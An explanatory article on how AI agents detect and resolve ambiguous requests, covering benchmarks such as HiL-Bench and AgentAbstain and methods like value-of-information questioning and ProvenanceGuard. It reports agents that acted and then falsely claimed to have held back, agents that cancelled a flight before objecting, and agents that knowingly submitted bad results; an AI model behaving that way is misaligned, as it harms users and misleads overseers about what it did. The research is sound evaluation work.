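Most benchmarks cannot detect silent commitment to a wrong reading, because their tasks give the agent all the information it needs and leave it nothing to ask about. NoisyToolBench, the earlier benchmark of unclear instructions, was an exception because its requests lacked information or could not be fulfilled with the available tools. But these problems were all present from the start, whereas an agent often discovers that it lacks something only after it has begun to work.

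Elfeki and colleagues built HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, to include such late discoveries. They began with 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half software problems and half questions that the agent must answer by writing an SQL database query. Annotators then introduced three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

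Each gap has one correct resolution, which the agent cannot look up and is very unlikely to guess. The rules exclude gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a standard default, such as retrying a failed operation three times. The agent can call a tool named `ask_human`, which uses another language model to compare the agent's question with a list of the gaps. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

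The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve.

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It is low if either is low, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

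The table compares how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information and when it had to decide for itself whether to ask questions. The last two columns describe the questions it asked in the second case.

| Model and type of task | Solved, full information | Solved, agent decides whether to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
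| GPT-5.4-Pro, SQL | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% |

Ask-F1 ranged from 18.8% to 62.0% on the SQL tasks and from 28.2% to 41.6% on the software tasks.

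The number of solved tasks drops so sharply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. If it has a 62% chance of resolving each gap, and the gaps are independent, it will resolve all four gaps in a typical task only about 15% of the time. An agent can therefore have a low pass rate even if it often asks. Recall is a more direct measure of the agents' judgement, and it was below 40% for every model on the software tasks.

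Elfeki and colleagues also classified more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and seldom noticed that they were missing information, so having someone to ask changed little. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Among the SQL failures in which it pursued a wrong objective or knowingly submitted a bad result, it did this in nine of 20 runs without a tool for asking questions and eight of 20 with one, though these samples are small.

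Newer models do much better. In the live ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 led in early December 2026 with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%. The ranking appears to use the same measure, success in at least one of three attempts. Some of the rise may come from changes in how Scale runs the test. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking but 24% in the paper's combined results, although GPT-5.4 scores about the same in both. Developers could also have trained on the tasks, two-thirds of which are public, or on similar ones. Even so, a rise from under 10% to nearly 80% makes it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to ask at the right time.

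### Agents that act first and object later

Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so an agent that assumes something is always missing has an advantage. The benchmark in *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using pairs of tasks. In one version, the agent has all it needs and should act. The other differs in one detail, such as a missing value or a contradictory record, so the agent should refuse or ask. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average.

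Across 263 pairs and 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired accuracy at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and held back in 59.1% of those where they should not. The test also covers situations other than unclear requests, such as broken tools and unusually risky actions. On the three types of gap, paired accuracy averaged about 51% for missing information, 39% for ambiguous requests and 33% for contradictory instructions. The models held back only 41% of the time when instructions were contradictory.

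Some agents noticed the problem only after they had caused damage. One task involved cancelling a flight and rebooking it under contradictory conditions. Seven of the models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out the contradiction, leaving the user with no flight.

Liu and colleagues took the runs in which the agent should have held back and sorted them by what the agent did and what it told the user. In 59.9% of these runs, the agent correctly refused or asked. In 19.7% it delivered the result as if nothing were wrong, and in 17.8% it took no critical action but did not explain the problem either. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have held back. This is particularly harmful because a user who believes the claim will not look for the damage. The rate varied by model, and GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the runs in which the task was to change something.

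A model's ability to complete tasks was a poor predictor of its restraint. If anything, a model that handled the "act" version of a pair correctly was slightly less likely to handle the other version correctly. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were from the first half of 2026, so the results may be out of date in the same way as those of HiL-Bench.

### Possible causes

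One explanation is that LLMs learn, in the main stage of their training, to predict how a text continues. A plausible continuation of a request contains plausible details, whether or not the user supplied them. The behavior of the deep research agents fits this explanation. When the question was vaguer, more of the words in their searches came from neither the question nor the documents they had found, and so presumably from training. Elfeki and colleagues similarly suggest that recall is low on software tasks because models have learned enough common programming patterns to fill most gaps with a confident guess. It is more obvious that a model lacks a company's private definition of an "overcrowded" school.

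Learning to predict text cannot be the whole explanation, because all these models learned to do that and they still differ widely in how often they ask. In the maintenance jobs, with the same software around them, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked the user a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Some of the difference must come from later stages of training.

Models can also detect ambiguity without mentioning it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they nearly always answered directly, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. The contrast is somewhat weaker than these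 figures suggest because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements may reflect a tendency to answer "ambiguous" rather than an understanding of what was unclear.

Su and Cardie blame the rewards used in training, which favour responses that people rate as helpful. Benchmarks create a similar incentive. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means Sam Patel. If a test marks only the final result and nobody can answer questions, guessing earns 0.7 points on average and asking earns nothing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of success scores better on average than asking. If the agent can ask and doing so carries a small penalty *c*, it should ask whenever 1 − *c* is greater than its chance of guessing right, assuming that the answer lets it finish the task. When a test gives a lucky guess the same mark as a careful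 question, developers can't tell from the score which of the two their agent did.

Evidence from models at different stages of training is consistent with this. *AbstentionBench*, which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, reports that the extra training that produces reasoning models made them 24% worse at declining on average. Liu and colleagues found that some generations of GPT and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more. But developers change many things between generations, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

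In the HiL-Bench training experiment, Elfeki and colleagues changed the reward directly. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model of moderate size, on 120 tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a run, it also received a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found. On the per-question points alone, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above 25%, so the scheme is designed to favour asking when in doubt.

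The team then tested the model on 30 tasks it had not seen. According to the team's blog post *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and by 17 on software tasks, and the model also solved more tasks. Training on SQL tasks alone improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller. The model must therefore have learned something more general than which facts tend to be missing from a database question.

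This shows that rewards can change how well a model asks clarifying questions. It does not prove that earlier rewards caused the fault, because training can also correct a weakness that came from somewhere else. The experiment also used the same kinds of inserted gap and the same simulated human in training and testing. Every task had gaps, so the experiment did not test whether the trained model would avoid needless questions when a request is complete.

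Many gaps are also invisible when the agent first reads the request. Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the `ask_human` tool but no access to the database or the business rules, and its recall fell from 63% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. An agent cannot ask which of seven rating columns the user means until it has seen that there are seven, so a single round of questions at the start would miss most of these gaps.

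But late discovery does not explain why an agent continues after it has seen the problem. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. These tasks were also not consistently harder than those where the problem was visible from the start. Reading more material may even make an agent less likely to ask. When Su and Cardie gave their models relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked fewer clarifying questions. The passages did not resolve the ambiguity, but they seem to have made the ambiguous questions look answerable.

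The software around the model also affects how often it asks. In the maintenance jobs, the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program and in 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex has a dedicated tool for asking, though they did not test this. Such a tool is not enough by itself, since every agent in HiL-Bench's main test had one. Instructions alone also failed in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), where prompted models asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact.

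### Why frequent questions are not enough

Data from everyday use seem more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and this training appears to have some effect.

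A count of the questions an agent asks doesn't measure how many important gaps it missed. To count those gaps, someone has to know what was missing from each request, as the HiL-Bench annotators did because they had removed the information themselves. Anthropic similarly notes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

HiL-Bench shows that an agent can ask many questions and still miss most of the gaps in a task. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, more than any other model in the main comparison and more than the average of 3.6 gaps per task. It found only 35.8% of the gaps, because most of its questions were about something else. GPT-5.4-Pro found nearly as many, 30.8%, with 1.8 questions per task. A calendar agent could similarly ask how long the meeting should last, whether to book a room and whether to send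 a reminder, and then move the meeting with the wrong Sam.

Anthropic used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped, and found that only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 21% were to collect test results or other diagnostic information. Users made 32% of their interruptions to provide missing technical context or correct the agent. Some of those probably concerned gaps the agent should have asked about, but the category is too broad to tell how many.

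Interruptions are a poor measure of misread requests because users can interrupt only after noticing that something is wrong. An agent that doesn't state its reading of a request gives them little to notice, and many users do not watch each step. New Claude Code users ran about 20% of sessions with automatic approval of every action, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising. But a user who sees the agent move a meeting with Sam to Tuesday may not realize until the day of the meeting that the agent chose the wrong Sam.

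## How can an ambiguous request be caught before the agent acts?

A misread request is easiest to correct before the agent makes its first call that changes anything. For the calendar agent, that is after the lookup returns meetings with two different people named Sam and before the call to `move_event`. The agent, or the software around it, can then look for other readings of the request, decide whether a question is worth the user's time, or show the user the planned change.

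### What makes a request ambiguous

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, define ambiguity by comparing two sets of solutions. H is the set of all solutions that meet the stated requirements, and H* is the set the user would accept. A request is ambiguous if H contains all of H* and at least one other solution:

H ⊃ H*

A request is ambiguous when more solutions fit its words (the set H) than fit the user's intention (the set H*). Suppose a user has Friday meetings with two people named Sam and tells an agent, "Move my Friday meeting with Sam to next week". H contains every move of either meeting to a free hour next week. If the user means Sam Novak and doesn't mind which hour, H* contains every such move of Novak's meeting. The request is then ambiguous about the person but not about the time, although it doesn't name a time. If the user can't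 do mornings, H* is smaller, and the same request is ambiguous about the time as well.

An agent can generate possible answers to a request, but which ones are acceptable depends on what the user wants. Methods for detecting ambiguity therefore need a substitute for that knowledge, and they often use the model's uncertainty, meaning how much its answers vary. Kobalczyk and colleagues warn that uncertainty and ambiguity are different. A model can give several answers to a clear request because the problem is too hard. It can also give the same answer every time to an ambiguous request if one reading is much more common in its training data.

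### Comparing several attempts

The request "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify ascending or descending order, so a model that writes the function several times may produce both. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation as a warning sign. It has the model write several programs for the same request, along with some test inputs. It then creates many more inputs by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, and runs every program on all of them.

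If the programs' outputs match, the system treats the request as clear. If they differ, the model compares the programs and writes a question about the difference. The system adds the user's answer to the request, and the model writes the final program. In a test with ten participants, the share of short Python problems that GPT-4 solved on its first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. With simulated users, its average across four benchmarks rose from 68.02% to 75.75%.

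*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies the same idea to 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine. A model translated each requirement into formal logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations were equivalent. It flagged 12 requirements. Two requirements gave thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which threshold applied at exactly 200. After a clarification step based on the solver's feedback, all the translations agreed. This means the model interprets the new wording in only one way, though the engineers might have intended something else.

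Before moving a meeting, an agent can write the call five times without executing it and compare the arguments. If three calls contain the identifier of Sam Patel's meeting and two contain Novak's, the agent should ask the user which one to move. Different values of `start`, however, may only mean that the user left the time open.

The method fails when all five calls contain the same wrong identifier, for example because Patel's meeting came first in the search results. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) recommends also comparing outputs from different models, which helps if those models tend to read the request differently. Sampling five times at every step makes a run roughly five times as expensive, so sampling only before calls that change something is more practical.

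### Choosing the most informative question

An agent that has found several readings still has to choose a question. Information theory measures the uncertainty among readings with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on as entropy:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

If the agent gives Patel a probability of 0.7 and Novak 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. It would be 1 bit if the two were equally likely and 0 if the agent were certain. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. The expected gain from "Which Sam do you mean?" is the full 0.88 bits, because the answer identifies the person. The expected gain from "Should I book a room?" is 0, because either answer leaves the two probabilities unchanged.

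The measure is more useful when there are many readings. With eight equally likely readings, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gains 1 bit, while a question about just one of them gains only 0.54 bits. The best yes-or-no question therefore divides the remaining readings as evenly as possible.

Kobalczyk and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The model samples several candidate solutions and a few candidate questions. For each pair of question and solution, it works out what the answer would be if that solution were correct. The program then calculates how evenly each question divides the solutions, asks the user the one that divides them most evenly, adds the answer to the request and repeats the process. It treats all sampled solutions as equally likely, whatever probability the model assigned them.

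They tested the procedure on 20 Questions, limited to ten questions and 15 target animals, with a score from 0 to 10 for how highly the model ranked the right animal at the end. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 with this procedure and 4.9 when it wrote the question it thought most informative. In a second test, the questions were test cases for a program, and the correct program supplied the answers. After four yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's solutions to a set of simple coding problems were right 85.6% of the time with selected questions and 70.8% with unselected ones. For the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the difference was about two points (81.5% against 79.6%), but it was 12 points on harder problems with open questions. Some of the improvement over asking nothing may have little to do with ambiguity, since worked examples can also help a model when the task is clear.

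The selection takes a lot of computation. With 20 solutions and five questions, the model has to produce 100 hypothetical answers in addition to the solutions and questions. Training can move that work out of the conversation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of an agent. Its reward was how much the user's answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that the model couldn't earn rewards with vague ones.

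On τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, this raised the success rate by 3.7% across five agents and added 0.3 steps per task. With one of the agents, the untrained version asked 4.2 questions per task and success fell from 15.4% to 14.9%, while the trained version asked 1.3 and success rose to 17.8%. It can ask questions only after a tool has returned a result, so it suits gaps that appear during the work, such as the second Sam, but it can't prevent damage done by the first call.

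### When a question is worth asking

Information gain measures how much a question would reveal, regardless of how much the answer matters. The value of information, a measure from decision theory, accounts for the consequences. It is the expected result of acting after the answer minus the expected result of acting now. The agent should ask if this value outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose the user would spend 20 minutes apologizing and rebooking if the agent moved the wrong meeting, but only 2 minutes answering a question. If the likelier reading of the request has a 70% chance of being right, acting on it wastes an expected 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes. Asking takes 2 minutes and prevents the mistake, so the agent should ask. If the likelier reading has a 95% chance of being right, acting on it wastes an expected 1 minute, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is a 10% chance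 of being wrong.

When the agent should ask depends on the stakes. If Sam Novak is flying in for the meeting and a mistake would waste ten hours, even a 5% chance of error means an expected loss of 30 minutes, so the agent should ask. The entropy is 0.29 bits whether the mistake would be minor or serious, so neither information gain nor a fixed confidence threshold can distinguish the two.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) implements this rule with prompts alone. The model writes down a probability for each thing the user might want and proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers. For each possible answer, it estimates how likely the answer is and how it would change those probabilities. The program then calculates how much better the best action would be, on average, after each question, subtracts a penalty for asking, and puts the highest-scoring question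 to the user. It stops asking when no question's expected improvement exceeds the penalty.

Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping online from requests with details removed. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question penalty, even though they had tuned the alternatives' confidence thresholds by hand for each one. The method doesn't need a threshold, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize mistakes and questions. In this experiment, the researchers made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

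The burden of a question also varies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty to messages up to a word limit, then a penalty that increases with length. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who helps with several tasks. If an agent looks something up instead of asking, that person is free to help with another task, and an agent with other work to do can continue while it waits for an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research in which the timing of an interruption affected people's results.

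The rule's main weakness is that it relies on the model's own probability estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the agent gives Patel a 95% probability because his meeting is first in the list, but there is a 30% chance that the user means Novak. The agent calculates an expected loss of 1 minute and acts, but the true expected loss is 6 minutes.

Kobalczyk and colleagues found signs of such bias in the game of 20 Questions. When they weighted the candidate animals by the model's own probabilities instead of treating them as equally likely, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 6.2 to 4.1, which was worse than choosing questions without any calculation. The open model Llama 3 70B dropped from 6.3 to 3.9. Equal weights are reasonable for choosing a question, but they don't solve the calendar agent's problem, because they would put every pair of readings at 0.5 each and the agent would ask about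 even the most far-fetched alternative.

The agent assigns no probability to a reading it never considered. For example, the user may mean Samira Khan, whose meeting didn't come up in the search for "Sam" because the calendar lists it as "S. Khan". The probabilities for Patel and Novak still add up to 1, so the agent can't tell from them that a third person is missing. If the agent happens to ask, the user can answer "neither", provided the question allows it. The experiments by Dong and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because in three of the four tasks the agent chose from a fixed list of 100 animals, 15 diseases or three flights.

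### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

An agent can be unsure for reasons that call for different responses. If it doubts that 10:00 on Tuesday is free, it should check the calendar again, but that won't help if it doubts which Sam the user means. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these kinds of doubt, so Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two numbers at every step.

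The agent first rates its uncertainty about the request. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means at least one detail is open and the user probably has a preference about it, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then explains the rating, proposes an action and states how confident it is that the action will help. If the request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask the user instead of acting. This requires an output format that allows questions, which some formats don't. Both ratings stay in the trace so that the agent can consider them later.

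Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop, WebShop, and a text-based household, ALFWorld, after removing details from half the tasks. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall like Ask-F1 but counts whole tasks instead of individual gaps. In the household tasks, average F1 was 73% higher with the two ratings than with a single confidence score.

The absolute results are less impressive, with an average F1 of 0.68 in the household and 0.46 in the shop. An agent that asked a question in every task would score 0.67. The household agents could to some extent tell incomplete requests from complete ones, since all five models decided correctly whether to ask in more than 60% of tasks. In the shop, only two of the five were right more than half the time. GPT-5.1's results differed especially widely between the two settings. In the household, 94% of the tasks in which it asked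 were missing information, and it asked in 48% of the tasks with missing information. In the shop, those figures were 27% and 11%.

The ratings also aren't comparable across models, so a developer has to tune the threshold for each one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced GPT-5.1's F1 on household tasks from 0.64 to 0.07 but increased DeepSeek-v3.2's from 0.72 to 0.88. Separating the two kinds of doubt gives the agent a clear reason to ask, but doesn't make the agent's self-assessment accurate. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions was higher than its success rate in every benchmark Matsnev used.

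The additional ratings may also distract from the task. Across all models and benchmarks, success averaged 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with the two ratings, although a difference that small could be partly due to chance.

### Tracing each argument to its source

A separate program can check where each part of a proposed call came from, rather than asking the agent how sure it is. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* describes such a program, ProvenanceGuard. It ignores calls to tools that only read information and checks all other calls in three stages, stopping a call as soon as it fails one.

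The first check is whether the tool suits the step the agent has planned. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money is the wrong one. The second check is whether each argument can be traced to something the user wrote or a tool returned. An argument can be inferred rather than copied, so $1,700 passes if the user mentioned owing two months of rent at $850 a month. But $300 fails if the only figure in the conversation is $30.

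In the last stage, a model checks whether the request and the results so far support more than one action. The model doesn't see the proposed call, because it might otherwise just justify that call. If the user has written "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could reasonably pay or decline, so the program blocks the payment and the agent has to ask the user which to do.

The invented 09:00 meeting time discussed earlier would fail the second stage, since neither the user nor the calendar supplied it. Sam Patel's event identifier would pass that stage, because the calendar returned it. The last stage should catch the ambiguity, because the same evidence also supports moving Novak's meeting.

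The test ran ProvenanceGuard with 11 models on recorded runs in which the agent had taken an action the user didn't want. In 148 such runs, mostly with unclear requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of these actions, while the same models missed 44.3% when asked directly whether the action was misaligned. In another 62 runs with a wider mix of errors, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%, while asking directly missed 32.4%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on this second set when asked directly than with ProvenanceGuard, so its three stages seem to help most with unclear requests and weaker models.

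ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 14.5% of the runs in which the action was right, compared with 10.9% for the direct question. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 34 such runs are too few to rule out a real increase. Of 326 runs that completed their task successfully, it intervened in 13.0%, compared with 31.2% for the direct question. Each case cost about one cent.

The last stage has a weakness that follows from the definition of ambiguity. It looks for other actions that fit the request, so it estimates H, but whether a question is needless depends on H*. If the user doesn't mind which hour the agent picks, moving the meeting to 11:00 has as much support as moving it to 10:00. The rule would block both if the models applied it strictly, but the low rate of interruptions suggests that they applied it loosely.

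ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's stated plan, so an action can pass because it fits a plan that was already wrong. It can't trace free text, such as the body of an email, because the agent is supposed to write that itself.

### Noticing the gap in software tasks

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured separately how much asking helps and how well agents notice that they should ask. They took 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, whose descriptions people had checked for completeness, and had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each. In the Full condition, the agent received the original description. In Hidden, it received the summary and couldn't ask anything. In Interaction, it received the summary and had to question a simulated user who knew the full description.

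Asking helped all six models solve more bugs, up to 74% more than in the Hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so the task was easier for agents that asked about them. Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 37% of the bugs when it obtained that information and 25% when it didn't.

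In a second experiment, the agents received either the full description or the summary and decided for themselves whether to ask questions. The table shows how often they asked none when given a summary and how often they asked any when given a full description. The neutral prompt told them to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one told them that their success depended on having all the details.

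| Model | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with the stronger prompt. Llama 3.1 began to ask about nearly everything, Deepseek-v2 asked less, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even though it solved more bugs when it was required to ask. These agents were much better at using answers than at recognising when they needed them.

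The summaries were probably easier to recognise as incomplete than most real requests, because GPT-4o had removed error messages and code that bug reports often include. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so they treated an agent that discovered the gap later as having missed it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the much higher HiL-Bench scores of late 2026 suggest that newer models notice more gaps.

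### What questions cost

People who work together often don't resolve ambiguity right away. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues in which one person told another how to build a structure in the game Minecraft. The builders almost never asked what an ambiguous phrase such as "the previous one" referred to, and instead guessed and waited for a correction. Language models given the same dialogues generated questions about such phrases more often.

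Some of those questions would have saved work. One builder guessed wrong and had to redo a large part of the structure. Many others would have been pointless. For instance, it makes no difference what "that" means in "that's perfect". The builders' behaviour fits the cost rule, because a misplaced block is usually quick to move.

A question can also be useless because the user doesn't know the answer or the agent could have found it. In the Ambig-SWE tests, Deepseek-v2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug wouldn't know. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per bug, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and got nearly as much information from four questions.

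*ASPI* (2026) reports that agents seeking clarification are more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

### Stating, previewing and confirming

One simpler safeguard, which doesn't require estimating how likely each reading is, is for the agent to state its assumption in its report: "I moved your 10:00 meeting with Sam Patel to Tuesday. Your 15:00 meeting with Sam Novak is unchanged." This is one sentence longer than "I've moved your meeting with Sam", and a user who meant Novak will notice the mistake at once. It's enough if the user can easily undo the action, but too late if the agent has already emailed Patel.

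A preview gives the user the same information before the action. It has to describe the call's effect in terms the user can check, such as the person's name, the old and new times and who will be notified. "Move evt_302 to 2026-12-08T10:00:00+01:00" is accurate, but hardly anyone could tell from it which Sam is affected. The preview should cover all the steps of a task that depend on each other. The agents in AgentAbstain that cancelled a flight and only then objected to the rebooking conditions would have had to present both steps before cancelling anything.

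Software can require confirmation, holding the call until the user approves it. This can catch a mistake even when the agent never considered the intended reading, because the user compares the planned action directly with what they meant. Someone who wanted to move Samira Khan's meeting will see Sam Patel's name and say no, even if the agent was certain. Confirming is also quicker than answering an open question. If it takes 15 seconds and a mistake takes 20 minutes to fix, confirming saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1.25%.

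That calculation assumes that users read what they approve. If they read only one preview in four, confirmation will catch about a quarter of the mistakes it could. Users probably read fewer previews when requests are frequent, since most of the actions will be fine. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that people tire of approving each step, as experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new ones.

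This is a reason to require confirmation only for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. The developer can label the tools that perform these actions in advance, so the agent doesn't have to judge the risk itself. The calendar agent could then move the meeting and state which Sam it chose, but ask for approval before emailing anyone.

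## How do schema validation and constrained decoding stop malformed tool calls?

Before a tool can run, software must read the model's call and match it to a function and its arguments. Schema validation checks the finished call against the tool's schema and returns any errors to the model, which then tries again. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema as the model writes the call one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket). Both methods enforce only the schema, so neither can detect a well-formed call that does the wrong thing, such as moving the wrong meeting.

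### Common defects in a call

Models usually write tool calls in JSON, the format used in the earlier examples, with braces, field names and values. The table shows five common defects in calls to `move_event`, the calendar tool that requires an `event_id`, a `start` and an `end`.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| The text does not parse as JSON | The closing brace is missing |
| Invented function name | The agent calls `reschedule_event`, which does not exist |
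| Missing or misnamed argument | The agent writes `start_time` where the tool expects `start` |
| Wrong type | `event_id` is the number 302, where the tool expects text |
| Forbidden value | `start` is "next Tuesday", where the tool expects a timestamp |

A misnamed argument can be harder to catch than the table suggests, because JSON Schema, the language developers usually write these schemas in, allows extra fields by default. If the agent writes `start_time` instead of `start`, a validator reports that `start` is missing but accepts `start_time`. If `start` were optional, the validator would report nothing, and the tool would probably ignore the new time. Developers can catch this error by setting `additionalProperties` to `false`, which makes the validator reject any field the schema doesn't list.

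The AgentRx results showed that agents usually recover from such mistakes, so preventing them saves time and money more often than it keeps a task from failing.

### Checking a call and trying again

Suppose the user has confirmed that they mean Sam Patel and wants the meeting moved to next Tuesday at 10:00. The agent writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_302",
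    "start": "next Tuesday at 10:00"
  }
}
```

The validator parses the text as JSON, which works, and finds `move_event` in the list of tools. It then compares the fields with the required ones and notices that `end` is missing. Both values are text, so their types are correct. Finally, it checks the formats and finds that "next Tuesday at 10:00" is not a timestamp. (Some validators skip this last check unless the developer turns it on.) The software does not run the tool and sends the model an error message instead:

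```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Nothing changed. Missing field: end. Invalid field: start must be a timestamp like 2020-01-31T09:00:00+01:00, got 'next Tuesday at 10:00'. Today is Wednesday 2 December 2026."
  }]
}
```

The message reports both errors, so the agent can fix them in one attempt. It gives today's date because the agent needs it to work out when next Tuesday is. The sample timestamp is from 2020 so that the mistake will be obvious if the agent simply copies it. The agent looks up how long the meeting lasts and tries again:

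```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_302",
    "start": "2026-12-08T10:00:00+01:00",
    "end": "2026-12-08T11:00:00+01:00"
  }
}
```

This call passes. It would also have passed with 15 December, because the schema contains nothing about which Tuesday the user meant.

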